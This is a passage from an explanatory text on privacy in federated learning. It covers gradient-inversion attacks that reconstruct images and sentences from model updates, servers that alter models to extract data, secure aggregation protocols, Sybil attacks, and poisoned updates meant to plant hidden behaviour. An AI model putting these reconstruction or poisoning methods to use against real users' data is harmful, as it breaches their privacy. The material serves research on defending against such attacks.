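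Batch size matters so much in attacks on updates because larger batches mix more inputs together. But larger batches do not protect every example equally. Many networks use neurons that switch off when $z$ is negative, and an example that switches a neuron off adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in a batch switches a neuron on, division at that neuron returns the example exactly.

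The same can happen in a classifier's final layer, which has a separate set of weights for each possible answer, or class. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that a batch usually has far fewer examples than the classifier has classes, so a single example dominates the gradient for most classes.

An attacker who has recovered one example can also remove it from the mixture. In the calculation above, the sums before averaging are (−0.17, 0.32) and 0.2. If the attacker has recovered the first input from another neuron, they can compute its contribution, (0.10, 0.35) and 0.5. Subtracting it leaves (−0.27, −0.03) and −0.3, and dividing the pair by −0.3 gives the second input, (0.9, 0.1).

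In federated averaging, a phone takes many training steps before sending an update, which is the sum of the changes from those steps. If every step uses the same example, the first layer's weight changes are all multiples of that input, so dividing them by the bias changes still recovers it. Using different examples mixes them in the update, much as a large batch would.

*The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy attacks, points out that local steps also hide the intermediate models from the server, which sees only the first and the last. An attacker who wants to reproduce the training has to reconstruct what happened in between. This did little to hinder Geiping and colleagues when they attacked an update computed from a single image. With an untrained network, their reconstruction was as good after 100 local steps as after a few.

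### Words and traits

An attacker can learn something from an update without reconstructing a message. Language models have an input table with a row of numbers for each word or word fragment (token) in their vocabulary. In many models, training changes a row only if its token appears in the training text. If an update changes the rows for "biopsy" and "Thursday", the server can infer that the person typed both words, though not in what order.

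In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) measured this leak on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. From a combined update computed on 128 film-review sentences, they identified 866 of the 921 tokens in the text, with no false positives. The leak is noisier in models such as GPT-2 that use one table for both input and output. There they found 875 of 906 tokens, but about four in five of the tokens they picked out were wrong.

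Updates can also reveal traits unrelated to the task. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a classifier on gradients to tell whether a batch included data with a certain property, or even one specific record. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose updates reveal whether the person wears a hat.

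These findings weaken the claim that an update is of little use for anything but training, because the server can still analyse the phone's update for other purposes.

### Searching for data that fit the update

Most networks for photographs begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, so simple division does not return the picture. Zhu and colleagues showed that a server could search for it instead. The server has the model, so it can compute the gradient that any guessed image would produce. It starts with random noise and adjusts the guess $x$ and its label $y$ until their gradient matches the observed gradient $g$:

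$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\ \lVert \nabla \ell(w; x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

This method, gradient inversion, recovered images almost perfectly from ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, and most of the wording of three sentences from the language model BERT. Conditions favoured the method because the researchers had replaced some components of ResNet-56 to make the mathematics smoother, and the models had random weights. It worked only for batches of up to eight examples and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

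Geiping and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, because gradients shrink as training proceeds but their direction still depends on the image. This let them reconstruct recognisable photographs, one at a time, from the gradients of a fully trained ResNet-152, a much deeper network. The results varied by picture. Two photographs of fish came out clearly, but one of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

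They also attacked the averaged gradient of 100 small images on another network, ResNet32-10. Most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few showed the object clearly. Average reconstruction quality would therefore understate the harm to the people whose pictures were recognisable.

Google's engineers wrote in 2019 that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of updates enhances privacy. Geiping and colleagues quoted this claim and replied that it is not true in general. An update limited to one task can still reveal the training image, and deleting the update later does not help if someone reads it on arrival.

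### Larger batches

By 2026 researchers could recover much larger batches exactly. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) use division to recover every example that is the only one to activate some neuron. They subtract those examples' contributions from the gradient, look for neurons that now respond to only one of the remaining examples, and repeat until no such neuron is left. Before each subtraction they check that the candidate would have produced the observed gradient, because subtracting a false one would corrupt every later step.

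The table shows the average share of a batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered from a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 small photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Smartphone activity data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
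| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Recovery falls sharply once too few neurons respond to a single example. In one batch of 256, the method recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive passes, then stalled at 61. It recovered atypical examples first, such as unusually dark photographs, because they activate neurons that few other examples activate. People whose data differ from the majority's may therefore be more exposed.

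The attack has strict requirements. The network must begin with a fully connected layer, which is unusual in networks that process photographs but common in those that process tables of measurements. The researchers used random weights, and the client sent the gradient of a single batch instead of training for several steps.

In several layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models, the gradient is built from combinations of the vectors that represent the client's tokens. An attacker trying to recover text can therefore test whether a candidate token fits the gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER (2024), an earlier attack of this kind, recovered batches of up to 128 sentences. The test stops working when the batch contains about as many tokens as there are numbers in each vector, because almost any token then fits.

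*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced this yes-or-no test with a gradual search for vectors that fit as closely as possible. Its tests included Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and the smaller EmbeddingGemma-300M. On models that read a whole passage at once, where earlier attacks did poorly, it reconstructed batches of up to 16 passages with a ROUGE-1 score of 60%. This score measures how far the individual words of the reconstruction overlap with those of the original, not the share of passages reconstructed correctly.

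Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences exactly in a harder setting, where the attacker was another participant who saw only the average of several clients' updates. The attacker generated likely sentences from the tokens in the averaged update, kept those whose gradients fitted it, subtracted those gradients and searched again. With four clients contributing 32 short film-review sentences each, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences from Pythia-160M, all correctly. The first pass found 51, and seven further passes found the other 49.

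Recovery fell to between 41% and 43% when the average included 512 sentences, and approached zero with even more sentences. The full method works only on one family of transformers, though a reduced version works less precisely on others.

### Servers that alter the model

All these attackers follow the protocol. A malicious server can attack more effectively because it chooses the model that the phone trains. Geiping and colleagues observed that reconstruction becomes nearly trivial if the server can insert a fully connected layer at the start of the network. The server could also swap two labels in the final layer, which makes a well-trained model appear badly wrong and so produces larger, more revealing gradients.

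In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) changed the network's weights but not its structure. They adjusted the balance of positive and negative weights so that each neuron switched on for very few inputs. More neurons then responded to just one example in a batch, and the server could recover each such example by division. From batches of 100, they exactly recovered more than half of the ImageNet photographs and more than 65% of the IMDB film reviews. The server needs only a small sample of similar data to set the weights.

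Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found that an honest-but-curious server recovered 21.5% of a batch of 256 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. A server that set the biases using a sample of similar images recovered 99.9%.

Phones might be able to detect such changes. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that altered models leave anomalies in their weights or gradients that clients can find. Boenisch and colleagues thought their own changes were hard to notice, and noted that a server could send the altered model to a few chosen people in a few rounds while everyone else trained the normal one. Detection also requires the phone to run software that inspects each model and was written by someone other than the suspected provider.

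### How realistic the attacks are

Valadi and colleagues argue that honest-but-curious servers pose a narrower threat than the early demonstrations implied. Many attacks relied on simplified networks or idealised training, whereas companies use models they have designed for performance.

Researchers tested the gradient-matching attack on current image classifiers and three object detectors. To make the test demanding, they assumed the server already knew the correct labels, and they improved the attack on networks that send summary statistics about each batch. To distinguish a weak attack from an impossible one, they moved a guess step by step from an uninformed start to the true image and checked whether the gradients matched better along this path than in random directions. If the match was no better, the search would have nothing to guide it.

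All three detectors resisted reconstruction under normal training, but one, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients ran it in the mode meant for making predictions. Classifiers were more resistant when their networks and training set-ups were closer to those that companies deploy. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern image classifiers and detectors, even when an update comes from a single image.

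They limit this conclusion to honest-but-curious servers that match gradients without a learned model of what the client's images look like. They mention an earlier attack that used such knowledge to reconstruct 224-by-224-pixel photographs from one type of modern classifier. Their study also shows that a failed attack does not prove a model is safe. Attacks on YOLOv8-nano failed in ordinary single-precision arithmetic because the match between gradients improved so slightly on the way to the true image, and the vulnerability appeared only in double precision.

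These results are consistent with the near-complete recovery of ImageNet batches, because that recovery required a different kind of network. An image classifier that starts with convolutions is much safer from a server that follows the protocol than a simple network trained on sensor readings or patient records.

The reply is weaker for text. Valadi and colleagues did not test language models, and the attacks on text exploit layers in ordinary transformers, so the attacker does not need an artificial design. But researchers demonstrated those attacks on large models, such as Pythia-160M and Gemma-3-4B, whereas Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that production systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, especially on phones. The text results therefore apply most directly to hospitals, banks or law firms that jointly adapt a larger language model.

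To recover the examples used in a training round, an attacker has to capture a device's update and do considerable work on it, while an intruder in a central store can read everything there at once.

### Narrowing the update

Engineers can make updates smaller or coarser, often to save bandwidth. Staab and colleagues define minimisation in machine learning as any change to data that reduces the information available to an adversary. By that definition, a smaller update counts as minimisation only if an attacker learns less from it. Researchers usually test this by attacking the update, but they cannot be sure how close their attack comes to the best possible one, as Staab and colleagues point out.

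Zhu and colleagues tried several kinds of compression against their own attack:

- Setting the smallest 1% to 10% of the gradient's entries to zero had almost no effect. At 20% the images showed visible flaws, and beyond that they were unrecognisable.
- Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 did not stop the attack.
- Storing each number in 8 bits stopped it, but the model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 53.7%.

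Removing gradient entries looked like a promising defence against a 2019 attack, because other researchers had found that training can succeed with more than 99% of the entries missing. But Kalikman and colleagues report that their 2026 attack on text still performs well when clients round their gradients to lower precision.

Clipping shrinks an update if its length exceeds a limit. This stops one client from having too much influence on the model, but it does little to hide the data, because it scales every number by the same factor. If clipping halves the single-example update from earlier, the phone sends (0.05, 0.175) and 0.25, and dividing the pair by 0.25 still gives (0.2, 0.7). In practice, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences with or without clipping. Recovery was also unchanged across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates.

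Clients can also train fewer parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they keep the original weights fixed and train two thin matrices whose product is added to those weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from a million to 2,000 times the chosen rank, or 256,000 at rank 128. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 numbers, so even this smaller update is easily large enough to hold several such images.

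*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports reconstructing images from rank-128 LoRA updates of vision transformers, with batches of 4 and 16. The attack uses an image generator already trained on similar pictures, so some of the detail in the reconstructions may come from the generator. Valadi and colleagues raise this problem about such attacks in general. The result shows that LoRA at this rank does not reliably protect images, but it does not show how much more protection a far lower rank would give.

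Adding random noise obscures the update without narrowing what it covers, and how well this protects the data depends on the attack. Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery to zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, DAGER recovered almost nothing, but Kalikman and colleagues' more tolerant search still scored above 70% on ROUGE-1. Zhu and colleagues needed noise with a variance of 0.01 to stop their attack on images, and that much noise cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%.

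Accuracy drops steeply when noise is the only protection for a phone's update. Each phone can add much less noise if the server sees only the sum of many updates, because that sum also contains the noise from all the other phones.

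## Early aggregation of updates, in memory and by cryptography

A server needs only the weighted average of the phones' updates to improve the model, and attacks on individual updates are a good reason to combine them as early as possible. A provider can do this with ordinary software, which requires phone owners to trust the provider, or with cryptography that keeps individual updates from the server.

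### Adding updates in memory

In the simplest version, each phone encrypts its update before sending it to the server. The server decrypts it in working memory, adds it to a running total and discards it. For a weighted average, each phone multiplies its update by its number of examples and sends both the result and the number of examples. The server divides the total of the weighted updates by the total number of examples. In the earlier example of federated averaging, updates of +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05 from phones with 100, 300 and 600 examples become 10, −30 and 30. Their total is 10, and dividing it by 1,000 examples gives the same average of +0.01.

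The running total takes up as much memory as a single update, no matter how many phones take part, so there is no technical reason to write individual updates to the server's disk. Google's production system holds decrypted updates and their keys only in memory, and its engineers and analysts can access only aggregated data.

Aggregating updates in memory removes several realistic risks. Analysts cannot browse people's updates, a stolen backup contains none, and an intruder who breaks in today cannot read yesterday's. But the server still handles every update unencrypted. An administrator who can read its memory could copy updates as they arrive, and the provider could change the program to save them without phone owners noticing. In-memory aggregation therefore limits access inside the provider's organisation but does not protect against an honest-but-curious server.

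### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total without seeing the individual updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed a protocol for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Phones often drop out, and they generally cannot connect to each other directly, so all their messages pass through the server.

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds the two results. The clients calculate modulo a fixed number, so results wrap around as on a clock. Modulo 100, for example, 116 becomes 16 and −15 becomes 85.

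Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 3 and 9. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 71, and clients 2 and 3 share 22.

| Client | Value | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 40 + 71 = 116 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 − 40 + 22 = −15 | 85 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 − 71 − 22 = −84 | 16 |

The server adds 16, 85 and 16 to get 117, which is 17 modulo 100, the sum of 5, 3 and 9. It learns nothing else from the three numbers, because every set of values that adds up to 17 fits them equally well. For example, the clients would have sent the same numbers if their values had been 1, 7 and 9 and the masks 40, 75 and 18.

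A real update is a long list, so the clients round each entry to a whole number and mask it separately. In *DisAgg*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found that the rounding hardly affects the model if the modulus is large enough, for example about four billion.

Sending a separate mask for each of a million entries to every other client would take far too much data. Instead, each pair agrees on a short seed, and both clients expand it into a full-length mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. They agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Client $i$ chooses a secret number $a_i$ and publishes $g^{a_i}$, in a mathematical setting where nobody can feasibly work back to $a_i$. Clients $i$ and $j$ can then both compute the same secret:

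$$(g^{a_j})^{a_i} = g^{a_i a_j} = (g^{a_i})^{a_j}$$

The server passes on the public values but cannot feasibly compute the secret from them.

### When a client drops out

Suppose client 3's battery dies after it has agreed on its masks but before it sends its number. The server has 16 and 85, which add up to 1 modulo 100. The two remaining clients' values actually add up to 8, and the totals differ because the masks that clients 1 and 2 share with client 3 have not cancelled. Once the server has those masks, it can subtract 71 + 22 = 93 from 1 to get −92, which is 8 modulo 100.

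The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for those masks, but they might drop out before answering, and the server would then have to recover their masks as well. Each client therefore backs up its secret key in advance, using Shamir's secret sharing to split it into shares for the other clients. Any $t$ shares are enough to reconstruct the key, and fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it.

For $t = 2$, the secret is the starting height of a straight line with a random slope. If the secret is 47 and the slope is 15, the three shares are 62, 77 and 92, the heights of the line after one, two and three steps. Anyone with the first two shares can work out the slope, 77 − 62 = 15, and then the secret, 62 − 15 = 47. A single share fits a line from any starting height, so it doesn't reveal the secret. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, such as 101. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines.

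The backup creates a new danger if client 3 was only slow. By the time its 16 arrives, the server has recovered the client's masks and can compute 16 + 71 + 22 = 109, which reveals the 9. A malicious server could get the same result by falsely reporting that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by having each client add a second, private mask. Each client also distributes shares of that mask's seed to the other clients. For each client, the server may ask the others for shares that reveal either the private mask or the masks that client has in common with others. Honest clients never hand over both kinds of share for the same client.

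Suppose the private masks are 12, 50 and 33, so that the clients send 28, 35 and 49. If all three respond, the server adds these numbers to get 112, then subtracts the private masks, which total 95, to get 17. If client 3 drops out, the server adds 28 and 35, then subtracts the private masks 12 and 50 and client 3's shared masks, 71 and 22. That gives −92, which is 8 modulo 100. If client 3's 49 then arrives late, removing its shared masks leaves 42, and the private mask still hides client 3's value, 9.

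The basic protocol has four steps:

1. Clients publish their public keys through the server.
2. Each client splits its secret key and private seed into shares, encrypts one share of each for every other client, and sends them through the server.
3. Clients send their masked updates.
4. The server announces whose updates have arrived. The remaining clients return the appropriate shares, and the server removes the masks from the total.

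In step 4, a malicious server might tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it had not, to collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues add a round in which clients sign the list of survivors they received, and each client checks that at least $t$ clients signed the same list.

The threshold matters too. Among $n$ clients, suppose $c$ collude with the server and give it both kinds of share, while the others give it one. The server can then collect at most $n + c$ shares about any client, and it needs $2t$ to remove both layers of masking. The protocol therefore requires

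$$2t > n + c$$

With 100 clients of whom 33 collude, a threshold of 67 is enough, because twice the threshold (134) is more than the clients plus the colluders (133). The sum then includes at least 34 honest clients, and the round can finish even if 33 clients drop out.

### What the masking costs

Bonawitz and colleagues measured the server's computing time for updates of 100,000 entries, using one processor thread and the version for an honest-but-curious server.

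| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

Dropouts add a lot of computation for the server, which has to regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with a surviving one. If 300 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server regenerates 300 × 700 = 210,000 masks, each with 100,000 entries. Each client does less work, about 1.7 seconds of computing in a group of 1,000.

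With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from longer entries. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, so every masked entry must be 26 bits long, 1.63 times its original length. Keys and shares account for the rest. With 16,384 clients, the factor rises to 3.62 because each client exchanges keys and shares with all the others.

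Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduced these exchanges by having each client share masks with only a small random group of neighbours. The size of this group grows only logarithmically with the number of clients. In the version for an honest-but-curious server, a billion clients can take part with the same computation and communication per client that the 2017 protocol needed for a thousand.

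They also considered a server that distributes the clients' keys honestly but misbehaves afterwards. In this case, each of 10,000 clients needs to communicate with just 3% of the others to be sure that its update is added to at least 5,000 others. These neighbours must be random, because a server that could choose them might surround a client with accomplices.

### One message per client

Even with few neighbours, the protocol has several rounds, and clients have to wait for each other. In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) give an example in which ten clients check in per second. Gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and by then the first may have gone offline. Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) acknowledge that its use has been limited because devices must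 stay online through several rounds.

Newer protocols let each client send a single message and leave, while a small committee helps the server unmask the total. In a simplified version, each client adds a random key to its value. With the values 5, 3 and 9 and the keys 31, 64 and 20, the server receives 36, 67 and 29, which add up to 32 modulo 100. The committee gives the server only the sum of the keys, which is 15 modulo 100, and the server subtracts it from 32 to get 17, the sum of the original values. In practice, encryption allows a short key to mask a long update, so the committee handles much less data than the server.

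In Willow, a client uploads less than 500 KB for an update of 100,000 entries, and the server uses 407 milliseconds of computing time per client. That is about 68 minutes for 10,000 clients, although a provider can spread the work over many processors. The tests used a committee of 100 members. More than half of the members must be honest, since a corrupt majority could help the server decrypt individual updates.

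The later protocol in *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) reduces committee traffic. The paper reports that with 1,024 clients, the server sends the committee over 100 times less data than in Willow or an earlier protocol called Flamingo, and the committee sends back over 300 times less. The amount does not depend on the number of clients or the length of the update.

In DisAgg, the committee does more of the work. Clients split their actual updates into shares, each committee member adds up the shares it receives, and the server combines the members' totals. With 100,000 clients and 100,000 entries per update, Mehmood and colleagues found DisAgg 4.6 times as fast as One-Shot Private Aggregation (OPA), the fastest earlier protocol in their comparison. They measured computing time on a server and estimated network time from typical 5G speeds.

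The gain requires committee members to download more data. For a million clients and a million entries, the fastest configuration would require each of 1,607 members to download over 12 GB in one round. A slower configuration reduces this to 269 MB and should still be three times as fast as OPA, but OPA's committee members would download only about 32 MB. Few phone owners would accept even the smaller DisAgg download, so the design seems better suited to shorter updates. DisAgg also assumes an honest-but-curious server.

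Google's newest system, which Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026, combines a one-message protocol with trusted hardware. Its first use is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, and it has not yet been used to train models.

### Two servers that do not collude

Another way to avoid several rounds is to use two servers run by different organisations. Each client splits its value into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. Modulo 100, the value 5 might become 62 and 43, 3 might become 18 and 85, and 9 might become 77 and 32. The first server's shares then add up to 57 and the second's to 60. Adding these totals modulo 100 gives 17, the sum of the three values, without revealing any client's value to either server.

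The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a protocol of this kind. According to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla began the work in February 2021. An IETF working group adopted the first draft in March 2022. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues published version 20, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, on 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus on the protocol, but it is still a draft because it is awaiting expert review and depends on another unfinished document.

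Companies already use the protocol, known as DAP. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) reports 4.5 billion contributions over more than three years. It estimates that the second server, called the helper, costs about $2,000 a month in cloud services to process 100 million contributions a week, or less than $5 per million. These contributions are measurements for usage statistics, and an update with a million entries would cost far more to process, because in such systems both servers do work in proportion to the data they receive.

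DAP keeps contributions private as long as one of the two servers follows the protocol, but the total is correct only if both do. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) doubt that this arrangement suits federated learning. They argue that one organisation can rarely isolate two of its own servers from each other, and that relying on an outside operator adds engineering work and operational risk. DAP's record suggests that outside operators can be practical for statistics, but provides little evidence about training. Having separate companies run the servers may not be enough to protect privacy either. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both servers store unencrypted shares with the same cloud provider, that provider can recombine them.

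### What a sum can reveal

Secure aggregation and two-server systems protect individual updates while the server adds them up, but the total can itself reveal something about an individual.

A total can reveal individual updates, most obviously when the group is small. If two hospitals train a model together, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. With three hospitals, two can combine their updates to work out the third's. DAP requires a minimum number of contributions for each total, but lets the organisations that use it choose the number, because the right minimum depends on what they measure.

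Large groups do not help if one client dominates the total. Suppose 99 phones have 100 examples each and another has 100,000. Under federated averaging, that phone's update has 91% of the weight in the average. Capping each client's influence reduces this problem.

A client can also dominate part of an aggregate update. If only one phone in a thousand has typed a rare surname, the other 999 may add nothing to the surname's row in a language model's input table, leaving that row of the total equal to the one phone's contribution. Bonawitz and colleagues describe the aim of secure aggregation as letting the server learn that someone in the group wrote a word, but not who. Hiding who wrote the word protects someone who typed "biopsy", but it gives less protection when the word is a surname that identifies the writer.

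Comparing totals can expose people too. If one total covers clients with the values 5, 3 and 9 and the next covers only the first two, the difference between 17 and 8 reveals the third client's 9. The groups need not differ by a single person. Suppose the server learns three totals, each covering two clients:

$$x_1 + x_2 = 8, \qquad x_1 + x_3 = 14, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 12$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $2x_1 = 10$, so client 1's value is 5.

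These calculations work if the values stay the same. In training, every round starts from a new model, so a phone's update changes even if its data does not, and subtracting one round's total from another's gives only an approximate result. A malicious server could make the result more accurate by sending out the same model again. DAP includes each contribution in at most one total and releases each total only once. This prevents subtraction between totals that reuse the same contribution, but not between totals that include new contributions a person makes from much the same data.

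An attacker who already has a particular record can test whether it was part of a total, which is known as membership inference. The attacker computes the gradient that the record would produce and checks how far the total points in the same direction. As a rough model, suppose each of $n + 1$ clients contributes one gradient of length $s$, and that all of them point in random directions in a model with $d$ parameters. If the record is present, it adds $s^2$ to the inner product that the attacker calculates. The other $n$ gradients add random variation with a standard deviation of

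$$s^2 \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

With 1,000 other clients and a million parameters, this is about $0.03\,s^2$. The record's contribution is more than 30 times as large, so the test would almost always be correct. Real gradients are harder to separate because they tend to share directions, and an update usually mixes many examples. But in a large model, a single record can still be detectable in a total over a thousand clients.

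The test does not identify which client held the record, but it can still expose private information. If the model trains only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that person's diagnosis. Adding noise to the total can limit this leak.

### Fake clients

Minimum group sizes protect people only if the other members are real. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. A server that wants one person's update could fill the rest of the group with fake clients whose contributions it knows. If the total is 17 and the fake clients sent 3 and 9, the real client sent 5. Even in a group of 1,000, if 999 fake clients all send zeros, the total is the real client's update.

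A dishonest server can also attack the protocol's key exchange. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a server could impersonate every other client during the sharing step, collect all of one client's shares and reconstruct its secrets. To prevent this, they assume a public registry of keys. Clients sign their messages and check each other's signatures against the registry, so the server cannot impersonate a registered client.

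A provider could still add devices it controls to the registry. Their signatures would be valid, and the limit of one third on colluding clients would no longer hold. The registry's operator must therefore check that each entry belongs to a separate, real device, and should not be the provider. Willow has no registry for ordinary clients, which makes joining easier, but an attacker could control all but one of them.

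Choosing participants at random makes it harder to surround a particular person with fake devices, provided the server cannot influence the choice. Mehmood and colleagues suggest using a public source of random numbers to select DisAgg's committee when the server may be malicious. Random selection gives little protection if most registered devices are fake.

Geoghegan and colleagues describe several defences for DAP:

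- Clients prove their identity, and the servers limit how much each may submit and check that every total covers enough different clients.
- An independent proxy removes network addresses and other identifying details before contributions reach the servers, so that an attacker cannot pick out one person's contribution.
- The servers add noise, which still protects a person if the attacker knows everyone else's contribution.

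DAP does not require clients to prove their identity, since many apps work without a login. Combining identity checks with a proxy also requires the proxy to check identities, so people have to trust another organisation.

A related risk arises in one mode of DAP, where the leading server decides which contributions go into each total. A malicious leading server could assemble a group entirely from one person's contributions and meet the minimum size without any fake clients.

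### Poisoned updates

Hiding individual updates also makes it harder to notice harmful ones. A participant might try to ruin the model or plant a hidden behaviour, such as making a keyboard suggest a particular website. A server that receives each update separately can reject one that is a thousand times larger than the rest, but under secure aggregation it can read only the total. If client 2 in the earlier example submits 60 instead of 3, the total is 74 instead of 17, and the server cannot detect that anything is wrong or identify who caused it.

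Bonawitz and colleagues expected to detect an obviously broken total and repeat the round with other clients, but recognised that a client could double its real values without anyone noticing. Checking the resulting model may not help either. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that the server may not have suitable test data.

One defence is to limit the size, or norm, of each update, measured either by its largest single entry or by its overall length as a vector. If the maximum length is 1 and the server takes a plain average over 1,000 clients, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.001 and a hundred attackers by at most 0.1. Honest clients can shrink their own updates to fit, but an attacker will not, so the server needs a way to check that each update is within the limit.

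A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that its hidden update is within the limit, and the proof reveals nothing else. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues considered this impractical, because even one such proof would have needed more resources than the whole aggregation protocol. By 2025 it had become practical for small models. The table gives the time that Ma and colleagues measured for a client using one processor thread.

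| Entries in the update | Proof about the largest entry | Proof about overall length | Proofs of correct masking and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 4,096 | 4.8 s | 0.3 s | 1.4 s |
| 16,384 | 14.1 s | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |

The first proof took roughly twice as long for 16,384 entries as for 8,192. If the time kept growing at that rate, the proof would take each client about 15 minutes per round for a model with a million parameters. A phone charging overnight could do this, but it might not stay connected long enough. Limiting only the overall length would take much less computation.

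In some earlier designs, including RoFL and ACORN-detect, the server has to abandon the round when a client fails the check, so a single attacker can keep blocking training. Armadillo and ACORN-robust instead remove that client's contribution and finish the sum.

Armadillo takes three rounds, while ACORN-robust takes between 9 and 13 with 1,000 clients, depending on how many are malicious. More rounds give clients more chances to drop out, so the server must wait longer in each round to keep enough of them. Ma and colleagues estimated total waiting time at 12 seconds for Armadillo and 90 to 130 seconds for ACORN-robust. They based these figures on simulated message delays, and had to estimate how much computation ACORN-robust needs because its designers had not implemented it.

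Armadillo protects privacy only against an honest-but-curious server, which may collude with some clients. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier claims of privacy against a malicious server fail under close analysis when the protocol also checks clients' inputs. A provider that adds these checks as a proven defence against malicious users may therefore have to give up proven protection against its own misconduct.

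Proofs also cannot show that a contribution is honest. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values between 80 and 250 cm. If 10 of 100 participants falsely claim to be 250 cm tall and the others average 170 cm, the overall average rises to 178 cm. Attackers can likewise design harmful updates that stay within a norm limit.

Robust aggregation rules reduce the influence of outliers by replacing the average with a statistic such as the median. For the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the average is 21.6 but the median is 2. The server cannot calculate the median from the total, 108, so it would need either the individual values or a more elaborate cryptographic protocol.

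A compromise is to divide the clients into random groups, add up each group's updates securely and take the median of the group averages. With 1,000 clients in 50 groups of 20, ten attackers can corrupt at most ten groups, which leaves the median within the range of the honest groups' averages. But the server then sees the total for every group, so each client's update is hidden among 20 instead of 1,000.

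## Deleting updates after use, and what deletion costs

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. A provider whose server reads them can still limit the risk by deleting each one immediately after using it. Deletion protects people from future intruders and from the provider later changing its mind, but it also removes evidence the provider may need.

### Why the server can discard an update

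The next model depends only on the current model and two totals: the sum of the weighted updates and the number of examples. In the earlier federated averaging example, the totals were 10 and 1,000, which moved the parameter from 0.50 to 0.51. Any other updates with the same totals would have produced the same model, so keeping the original updates could not improve it. Some servers carry part of one round's step into the next, but they compute that part from past totals too.

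Deletion also saves storage space. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Gboard's next-word predictor had about 1.4 million parameters and was trained with 1.5 million users over 3,000 rounds. If each user sent one update with four bytes per parameter, an archive of the updates would fill 8.4 TB, while the running total takes up 5.6 MB.

### One update in Google's system

An update starts from a database on the phone, which Google calls an example store. A keyboard's store might record which suggestions the app showed and whether the user accepted them. The training software fetches the examples its task needs, computes the update, uploads it and clears its temporary files.

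The phone sends its update with an API key, which authorises the request but is not specific to the device, and an attestation token, which helps the server reject botnets. The upload also reveals the phone's IP address. Zhang and colleagues write that the token contains no device identifier, and that the service discards the key, the token and the connection details before aggregation. After that, nothing attached to the update identifies the phone, although the numbers in the update may still reveal something about the phone's owner.

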